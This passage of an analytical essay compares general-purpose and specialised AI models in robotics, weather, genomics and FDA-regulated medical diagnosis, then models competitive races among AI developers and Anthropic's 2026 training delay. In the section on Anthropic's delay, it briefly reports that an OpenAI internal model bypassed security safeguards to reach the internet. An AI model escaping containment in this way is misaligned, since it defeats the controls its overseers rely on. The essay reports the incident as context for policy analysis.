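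Speed also favours purpose-built models. A robot that is losing its balance can't wait several seconds for a chatbot to respond. For the first Gemini Robotics model, in 2025, Google DeepMind shrank a version of Gemini until it answered in under 160 milliseconds, and added a small program on the robot that turned each answer into a series of movements, so that the robot could receive 50 commands a second.

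Google DeepMind made its specialised robot model by training a general model, which could already interpret images and instructions, to produce movements. General models may replace older robot software in this way, as the starting point for its successors. Such a successor may be good at only a narrow range of tasks but still accept any instruction in plain English, which makes it harder to predict than a machine that repeats one programmed movement.

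### Weather, genomes and molecules

General models are a long way from replacing specialised ones in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which it published in 2023, on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead and repeats this 40 times to make a ten-day forecast. It beat the leading physics simulation, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, its 2024 successor for estimating the chances of different outcomes, beat the centre's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the centre began running its own AI model alongside the simulation.

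A language model would find even the format of a forecast difficult. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points, or roughly 235 million numbers for every step. A ten-day forecast therefore contains

40 × 235 million ≈ 9.4 billion numbers

Even at one token per number, writing out 14 forecasts would take about as many tokens as OpenAI's agents used to solve Navier–Stokes. GraphCast makes a forecast in under a minute on one chip.

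In genomics, AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements of how cells use them. When Google DeepMind introduced it in June 2025, it beat the best other models on 22 of 24 tests of these predictions, and matched or beat them on 24 of 26 tests of predicting a mutation's effects. Some of those models had been built to predict only one kind of measurement, so AlphaGenome could replace several narrower programs, though it works only on DNA.

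These comparisons show which specialised model is best, but none includes a general language model, so the evidence on whether general models can replace specialised ones is indirect. Some comes from Claude's protein binder campaigns, in which Claude could write any software it liked but still relied on specialised models to predict molecular structures. The experts who wrote its prompt evidently thought those models could predict structures better than Claude could.

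### What protects a specialised model

General models learn from what people write down, which includes proofs. Measurements of air pressure or the positions of atoms rarely appear in books, so a model trained on every meteorology textbook would still have learned from very little weather data. This gap in general models' training data is probably what most protects specialised models from being replaced.

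General models are less likely to replace specialised ones where customers need many answers, because each answer from a general model costs more. OpenAI's mathematical results took the equivalent of about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service on average, which is reasonable for a theorem that people have wanted for decades. A drug company that wants to screen a million molecules can't spend three hours on each. Specialised models lose some of this advantage as computing gets cheaper, but they get cheaper to run too.

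Building physical structure into a specialised model has turned out to be less of a defence against general models. AlphaFold 2 had components designed to handle rotation, because turning a protein doesn't change its shape. AlphaFold 3 dropped most of these, worked directly on the positions of atoms and learned about rotation from examples. It was more accurate for many kinds of molecule, and it covered DNA, RNA and drugs as well as proteins. A developer of general models wouldn't need to rediscover all of AlphaFold 2's design to compete, but it would still need the data.

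Easy scoring does not protect specialised models from being replaced by general ones for long. It does make specialised models simple to train and sell, since biologists can compare a predicted structure with a measured one, and forecasters learn tomorrow whether today's forecast was right. But mathematics has the clearest scoring of all, and that helped general models learn to reason. Clear scoring gives an advantage to whichever developer can pay for the most training.

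### The case that specialisation wins

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that the field is wrong to aim for general intelligence. It holds that even humans are specialised but fail to notice what they can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, yet an easily written program can beat him. The paper proposes aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any human task and to do useful tasks beyond human ability. It would be measured by how fast it learns.

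A mathematical argument against general models rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. The theorem rules out a machine that is good at literally everything. It has little bearing on Claude or Gemini, because nearly all of those possible problems are random noise that nobody wants to solve. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so one model may do well on most of them.

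Limited resources give them a better argument. A model that spreads its training over many tasks has less for each, and tasks can interfere with one another, an effect known as negative transfer. But this assumes that the general developer and the specialised one have similar budgets. Suppose the general developer has B times as much to spend, divides it evenly among n tasks, and a share s of what the model learns from each task carries over to every other. Compared with the specialised model, its effective training on any one task is

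B × (1 + s(n − 1)) / n

A general model might have 1,000 times the training budget of a specialised one but split it evenly across 10,000 tasks. If 1% of its training on the other tasks carries over to a given task, it gets about ten times as much effective training on that task as the specialised model. If only 0.01% carries over, it gets a fifth as much. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern of the cases. Reasoning carries over well from code to proofs, so general models won in mathematics because of their huge budgets. Very little carries over from text to predicting air pressure.

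Goldfeder and colleagues also expect models that write one token at a time to fail at long tasks because errors accumulate, a problem Huyen warned about in agents. At one error per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of being flawless, but Alpöge's proof passed every check. Like Huyen's figures, the calculation leaves out the repair of errors.

They anticipate some of these difficulties. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods using more computing tend to beat methods relying on human knowledge of a subject. They say designers will need to know less about proteins, but a protein model will still benefit from training only on proteins. AlphaFold 3 fits this view well. They also allow that a general model might match a specialised one if it sends different tasks to different parts of itself. This makes their thesis hard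 to test, since they could explain any general model's success by internal specialisation. Williams raises the related possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

Specialisation inside a general model doesn't help a customer who wants a system with limits, because the part that proves theorems is sold only with all the others. An adaptable system would have the same drawback even if it did only one job at a time. If it could master protein folding one week and computer intrusion the next, it would stay narrow only as long as its owner controlled what it learned. AlphaFold, by contrast, is predictably limited to molecules because it can't learn anything else by itself.

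## Diagnostic AI: from reading one scan to running a case

AlphaFold stays narrow because of how its developers trained it. Diagnostic programs in the United States have a second limit, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises each one only for its intended use.

### One disease and one camera

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and patients often notice only when their sight begins to fail. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for this damage. An assistant in an ordinary clinic takes the pictures with one model of camera. If the pictures are clear enough, the program gives one of two recommendations: see an eye specialist, or come back in 12 months.

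IDx-DR gives patients a result without a doctor reviewing the images. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it caught about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, roughly 240 would have more than mild disease. The program would miss about 30 of them and send about 70 people without it to a specialist. The company accepts liability for the program's errors, so it has a reason to reduce both kinds.

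Two months earlier the FDA had authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for a blocked artery on a brain scan and sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. Later in 2018 the agency cleared Aidoc's software, which flags suspected bleeding in the brain. Doctors still read every scan, so a patient whose stroke the software misses should wait no longer than before. These programs do slightly more than IDx-DR, which sends no messages, but they leave the diagnosis to a person.

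### What the law attaches to a device

The FDA determines a product's intended use mainly from its maker's claims in labels and advertising. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This means that both have the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. IDx-DR and ContaCT had no equivalent on sale, so their makers used a route called De Novo. It creates a new category of device, which makes later applications easier because they can cite it.

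A maker needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a device that rarely changes, such as a hip implant, better than a program that improves whenever its maker retrains it. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will test each one and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

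For example, the maker of an eye-screening program could plan to retrain it on more photographs or support a second camera, provided it still catches a stated share of cases. The maker couldn't use the plan to add screening for glaucoma, because that would be a new purpose. Such a plan allows changes to a program's weights but not to its purpose, which is what changed when agents took over protein models without altering their weights.

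The FDA's public list of AI devices held about 1,250 entries in July 2025, roughly three quarters of them in radiology. It had been growing by more than 200 a year, so it would now hold around 1,500. Most of these devices perform one task or a few closely related ones.

### A dozen vendors for one chest scan

A chest scan can show more than 20 kinds of finding, including clots, nodules, broken ribs and fluid around the lungs. A hospital that wants software for all of them may have to deal with a dozen vendors. Each vendor needs a contract, a security review and a connection to the hospital's image archive.

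The false alarms also add up. Suppose a hospital runs 20 separate detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. If their errors are independent, the share of healthy scans that receive at least one false flag is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A radiologist who must dismiss false flags on two out of every three healthy scans will soon stop paying attention to them. A single program that weighs all the findings together could set its thresholds to limit false flags. Hospitals therefore have sound medical reasons, as well as commercial ones, to want a program that covers many findings.

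In several countries, the Australian company Annalise.ai sells a program that checks chest X-rays for 124 findings. In the United States, the FDA cleared the company's software for only a handful of findings at a time, because each one needed its own evidence. This requirement kept the US product narrower than the one the company had already built.

Developers have responded with foundation models, which they train on large, varied datasets and then adapt to many tasks. Aidoc's is called CARE. The FDA cleared the first product based on it, which flags rib fractures, in early 2025, and in January 2026 cleared another that flags more than ten urgent conditions on abdominal scans. The FDA still authorised a list of findings, but adding to the list is now much cheaper for Aidoc because it no longer has to build a new model each time.

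Reporting agents go further and draft the radiologist's whole report. Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, built one. In a 2025 study of about 24,000 X-rays, its radiologists finished their reports roughly 15% faster when they started from a draft. A draft can mention anything on the image, so a regulator can't easily test it one finding at a time. At the start of 2026, the FDA had apparently not cleared any program to write a complete diagnostic report from images. Northwestern could use its own without clearance because it wasn't selling it.

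Microsoft offers hospitals a healthcare agent orchestrator that works inside Teams, Word, PowerPoint and its 365 Copilot assistant. Stanford, Johns Hopkins and other cancer centres are exploring it for complicated work such as tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Doctors can use it without leaving their general office software, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell where the medical product begins and ends.

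### One model playing five doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO takes a case from the first complaint to a final diagnosis, deciding along the way what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the design, and *Science* published the results on October 22, 2026. Microsoft considers the work a step towards what it calls "humanist superintelligence".

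A case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. One concerned a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. A single language model then plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises it after every new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
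- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would show the same thing, and vetoes expensive ones that probably won't help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist under the names given and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, then chooses one of three actions: asking questions, ordering tests or committing to a diagnosis. Each visit for questions and examination costs $300, and test prices come from a large American health system's list. An optional budget tracker shows the total so far and the price of each proposed test, so the panel can cancel some tests before paying for them.

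Choosing tests well is hard because a test can seem reasonable without helping to tell the likely diseases apart. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and a test comes back positive in 90% of patients with either. A positive result leaves the probability of each at 50%. If the test were instead positive in only 10% of patients with the second disease, a positive result would raise the probability of the first to 90%. Nori and colleagues compared cases and found that OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, tended to order tests that seemed reasonable but did little to distinguish between diseases.

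In one of their examples, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. The model alone settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser, which the patient admitted swallowing. It confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795. The researchers picked this case to show the panel at its best, but it illustrates how a good question can replace an expensive test.

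The five doctors in MAI-DxO are sets of instructions to a general-purpose model, which was GPT-5 in the main tests for *Science*. Microsoft did not train a medical model for this work. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* lists the other model families the company tried, including Claude, Gemini, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek. Only the scaffold is specific to medicine, so the same model could write software or plan a holiday if given different instructions.

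### Where the accuracy comes from

Microsoft tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% correctly. Generalist doctors diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

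GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases without the panel and 83.2% with it, according to *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. The general model therefore accounted for about 43 percentage points of the system's 47-point lead over doctors who could use references, and the panel added only about four, or some 13 cases. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor's commentary, also credits the underlying models with most of the gain.

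The panel helps weaker models more. In the 2025 tests it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. For o3, then the strongest, the standard version raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, a gain too small to rule out chance. A version that ran several panels and combined their answers reached 85.5%. The panel may help partly because its explicit lists make up for a weakness in language models. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a Harvard study in which models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives.

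Even without Microsoft's orchestrator, the model acted as an agent in these tests. Nori and colleagues gave it a short prompt explaining how to ask questions, order tests and submit a diagnosis, and it chose its own steps. It was less methodical and a few points less accurate than with the orchestrator, but a dozen lines of instructions were enough for a general model to run a case.

Researchers can also train a model to direct the whole diagnostic process. *DxDirector* describes a fairly small language model that does this, starting with only a patient's vague complaint. The paper treats the usual arrangement, in which models assist with parts of the job and doctors do the rest, as the shortcoming to overcome. A hospital couldn't turn such a model into a mere adviser by removing its scaffold, because the tendency to direct the case would be in the model's weights.

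MAI-DxO's clearest advantage over a bare model is its lower cost. In the 2025 tests, the panel cut o3's spending from $7,850 to $4,735 a case. In the *Science* results, as Antipov reports them, the cost depends on the budget.

| Who worked up the journal cases | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 83.2% | $5,431 |
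| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, with a tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that diagnosis costs less when the orchestrator designs the process, but this is true only of the versions with a budget. Without a budget, the system's diagnoses cost 15% more than the doctors'.

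Choosing the budget is also a powerful form of human control. A hospital that imposed the tighter budget would save $4,128 a case compared with no limit, but would get about 11 more diagnoses wrong in every 304, a saving of roughly $115,000 for each extra mistake. A manager could make that decision once, in a settings menu, and it would affect more patients than any single doctor's approval of a test.

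### What the simulation left out

The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone. For the 2025 version, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience, 17 of them in primary care. They spent about 12 minutes on a case, and the best of them got 41% right. Microsoft barred them from looking anything up, partly because the original articles were online. The later version let doctors use references and included some who worked in emergency medicine.

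A generalist faced with a case this strange would refer the patient. 박 (2026), in the Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle such cases. Nori and colleagues call the performance superhuman, but they also ask whether the fair comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team. Nobody has yet shown that the system beats the best human experts, because the comparison didn't include them. They would have to be very good to match it, though, since it now gets only one case in six wrong.

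The setting was artificial in other ways. A language model called the Gatekeeper had the full case file and released a finding only in response to a specific request. If a doctor or the AI ordered a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result. Another language model graded the final answers, and a third helped to price the tests. All three were general models, as was the AI making the diagnoses.

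Microsoft had doctors review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies. They found eight that might be a problem and agreed that none had given the diagnosis away. The marking mostly matched human doctors' marking and was, if anything, too strict. Microsoft also held back the 56 newest cases, most of them too recent for the models to have seen in training, and the system did about as well on those.

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," but every case in his own benchmark opens with a short one. The simulated patients never forgot a symptom, lied about drinking or left before they had a diagnosis. Every patient in the journal cases was also ill, so a program that never concludes that someone is healthy would lose no marks. In a waiting room full of people with headaches, that program could do serious harm by searching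 for rare diseases.

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model under more realistic conditions. They gave it actual emergency records and graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 55% (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). This lead is far smaller than the one in Microsoft's emergency cases. The studies used different models and methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller lead is probably a better guide to what a hospital should expect.

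Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same Boston hospital. Patients will talk to it while they receive ordinary care, and researchers will compare its conclusions with those of doctors who assess the patients independently. The Express Tribune reports that the first task will be triage in emergency waiting rooms. Yesil also mentions a trial at the Mayo Clinic.

The system will not influence treatment in the Boston study. This limit comes entirely from how the system is deployed, because the scaffold has ordered tests in simulation from the beginning. A hospital that liked the results could connect those orders to its laboratory, just as a laboratory can connect a protein model to a robot.

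### Doctors who rely on the machine

Most authorised devices depend on a doctor to catch their mistakes. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues tested how well this works. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists knew they had to make their own judgements. The least experienced group got about 80% of the scans right when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

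Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 study, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 seem to have used it like a search engine and trusted their own first impressions.

But a person and a program can do better together than either alone. *LungDiag* describes a specialised system that diagnoses lung diseases from health records. On a measure that penalises both missed and false diagnoses, where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.745 and the best of nine lung doctors scored 0.541. Doctors who used the program scored 0.834. ChatGPT 4.0 scored 0.440, although general models have improved a lot since. The doctors presumably noticed things that the program missed, but they may lose this advantage as programs improve,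 as chess players did.

Long use of a program may also weaken the skills needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they used it for some patients and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of those they examined without it.

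If the software caused this, a few months of using it led experts to make about a fifth fewer detections when they worked without it. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The sample of nineteen doctors was also small. But the result should worry any hospital that relies on its doctors as a backup for when the software fails.

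### Decisions without a clinician

IDx-DR was the first device that the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor, and the agency has since cleared at least two competitors for the same job. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink has been approved since 2022 to sign off chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong. It passes all the others to a radiologist.

Utah went further in January 2026, when the start-up Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs under a state programme that relaxes some rules for AI trials. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can issue them without approval. If the doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1.2%. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it is a weak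 guarantee for a blood thinner, where one wrong renewal in 100 would hurt people.

Regulators let these systems operate without a doctor largely because the systems do so little. A regulator can learn most of what it needs to know about a program with two possible answers by testing it on a few hundred patients. No trial of that size could cover everything in a full radiology report, so the broader products still need a doctor's signature. Narrowness has therefore made it easier to remove the human in medicine, which gives a company that wants full automation a reason to keep its product narrow.

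### Assistants that claim no medical purpose

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps to it and ask what their test results mean. OpenAI said at the time that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. The company says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment.

That sentence matters legally because a product falls under the device rules only if it has a medical purpose, and the FDA looks for that mainly in the maker's claims. A general assistant that claims only to inform people or encourage healthy habits can largely stay outside the rules whatever its users do with it, though the FDA could still decide that the company's advertising shows a medical purpose. A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and the professional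 can review the reasons for its advice, but a program sold to help patients diagnose themselves would not qualify.

People may well act on what these assistants tell them. Harvard Medical School's *If AI can diagnose patients what are doctors*, an essay by a doctor, mentions surveys in which many people trusted AI diagnoses more than those of professionals. An expert quoted by Medical Brief warned that the Boston emergency study didn't justify replacing medical advice with free AI tools.

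A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* supports the warning. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Language models given the same descriptions named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who talked to those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Users left out important details or didn't recognise the right suggestion among several. The models were older than GPT-5, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a model's benchmark score is weak evidence of how well it will help a patient who has to type in the symptoms.

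Device law has limited companies to selling narrow diagnostic products. Annalise.ai's program could look for 124 findings, but its American customers got only a few of them, and companies still apply for clearance to make small additions. On the day *Science* published Microsoft's results, Yesil's website also reported that the FDA had cleared a third non-invasive AI tool for examining the heart's arteries.

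The law has not kept diagnostic models narrow, and it has little control over software that isn't sold for diagnosis. Hospitals can build their own models, and doctors can ask a chatbot about a case between appointments. The Express Tribune has reported that Alibaba open-sourced a model for detecting cancer and 150 medical conditions, so a hospital with its own computers may not need a vendor.

The rules could discourage the more careful product. If Microsoft sells MAI-DxO to diagnose patients, it will need authorisation for the whole system and will have to justify replacing GPT-5 with a newer model. Nori and colleagues see it as an advantage that hospitals could change the underlying model without having to "version chase", but a regulator would want evidence that each change was safe. Meanwhile, anyone can describe the same symptoms to a general assistant, which lacks MAI-DxO's panel to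 look for contrary evidence and question the cost of each test.

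## What competition does to a developer that holds back

A developer can believe that its customers would be safer with a program that only advises, and still build one that acts. If a competitor sells an agent that does the whole job, some customers will switch to it, partly because they no longer have to pay for human review. The cautious developer then has less money for research, so its program's advice may get worse. The developer may also conclude that its caution protected nobody, since the customers who left are using an agent anyway.

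Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) highly capable AI that mostly keeps to one domain and has real limits on its autonomy. He acknowledges a "collective action problem", because less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. Developers might all prefer that everyone hold back, even though each could do better by moving ahead.

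### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

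c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A careful team that loses the race does not affect this risk.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

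The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same level of safety and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

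s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Adding teams makes the competition more dangerous because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by being reckless.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. At that value, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

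| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, halving the enmity between five ignorant teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies the same model to a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profits they make. Such a promise should make each developer care less about who wins.

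More surprisingly, knowledge can make teams less careful. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When every team has full information, the winner's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a small lead limits how cautious the leader can be.

Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With more teams, a strong one is more likely to win, and strong teams have little need to take risks. At μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

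### Two companies and one choice

Keeping a product advisory is one kind of precaution. Suppose two companies sell software for handling insurance claims, and each must decide whether its product will only advise or will settle claims autonomously. Each earns $50 million a year if both make the same choice. If only one goes autonomous, $30 million of business moves to it from the other. An autonomous product also costs its maker $10 million a year in accidents. The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars. (All the numbers are invented.)

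| | B sells advice only | B goes autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| A sells advice only | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A goes autonomous | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

A earns $20 million more by going autonomous, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both go autonomous and each earns $40 million instead of the $50 million they would have earned by both holding back. Even a company that prefers to sell advice will go autonomous unless it is willing to give up $20 million a year.

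The dilemma depends on the payoffs. If autonomous products brought in enough new customers, both companies would gain from switching to them, although accidents might still harm third parties. Other changes to the payoffs would make restraint last.

| What changes | Both advise | Goes autonomous alone | Left behind | Both autonomous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 70 | 20 | 40 | Both go autonomous |
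| The law makes each company pay $40 million for its accidents | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Both keep to advice |
| Most buyers distrust autonomy, so only $5 million of business moves | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 | Both keep to advice |
| Accidents cost $40 million for a company acting alone, $10 million if both act | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | Either outcome can last |

The last row is realistic because courts often judge carelessness partly by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so making a system autonomous looks reckless only until a competitor does it too. Each company then holds back only while it trusts the other to do the same, and a convincing rumour that one has gone ahead could end the restraint.

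Buyers can also punish developers that skip precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which precautions cost money and slow development. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that buyers find out which developers skipped precautions and stop buying from them. Two developers share each round's income in proportion to their speed. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, its share against a careful rival rises from a half to two thirds. A one-in-four chance of exposure brings its expected share back to a half, not counting the money saved on precautions and the prize for finishing first.

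### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

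*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. OpenAI had a more pressing reason when it delayed training its most powerful models in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet.

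Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half the lead of a company three months ahead. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from the AI Futures Project's modelling, which estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is delayed, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

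Anthropic has a less conspicuous rule that may do more. After training any model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the project expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

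Slowing down is useful only if people use the extra time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. They therefore get less safety research out of each generation. By the same reasoning, two or three extra days add very little research, and Anthropic's transfer of staff could easily matter more than its delay.

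The forecast measures how much the danger is postponed, not the cost to Anthropic. A customer who wants a better model now may buy one from a competitor, and pausing releases could lose Anthropic more sales than delaying training. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors didn't visibly object, but one day's price is weak evidence and the rise may have had other causes.

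Anthropic's restraint was about timing. It still sells agents, and earlier in the year it had changed its coding product to require fewer human approvals by default. Its conduct is some evidence that a leading company can slow down on its own, but not much evidence about whether such a company could go back to selling only advice.

### Can competition reward caution?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is like a preference among buyers in the two-company game, except that engineers choose between the companies.

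He also acknowledges a tension in this strategy. A company has more influence over its competitors when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), separates what one company can do alone from what needs cooperation. Anthropic could give outside evaluators access to its work without waiting for anyone. Shared limits on the rate of progress would require agreement from the other companies, and government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of a pause by one laboratory that "It would change who the front-runner is".

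Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf pointed out in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. The company went public on November 19 and announced the training delay eleven days later. Karpf is right that the public can't rely on a company to keep holding back when doing so loses it money. But "cannot" is too strong, because liability and wary buyers can bring a company's interests closer to everyone else's.

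Rivalry between countries is harder to reduce. Amodei writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, a position that counts as high enmity in the race model. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even a leader that used its whole lead for caution would have about a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement binding the companies from outside.

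For a time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself or training models above a certain size. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, quote Suleyman calling this "a big limitation". After the limits were lifted, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team. Suleyman said that developers should go "as fast as possible" within the constraints of making sure AI does no harm.

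### Companies that profit from a narrow product

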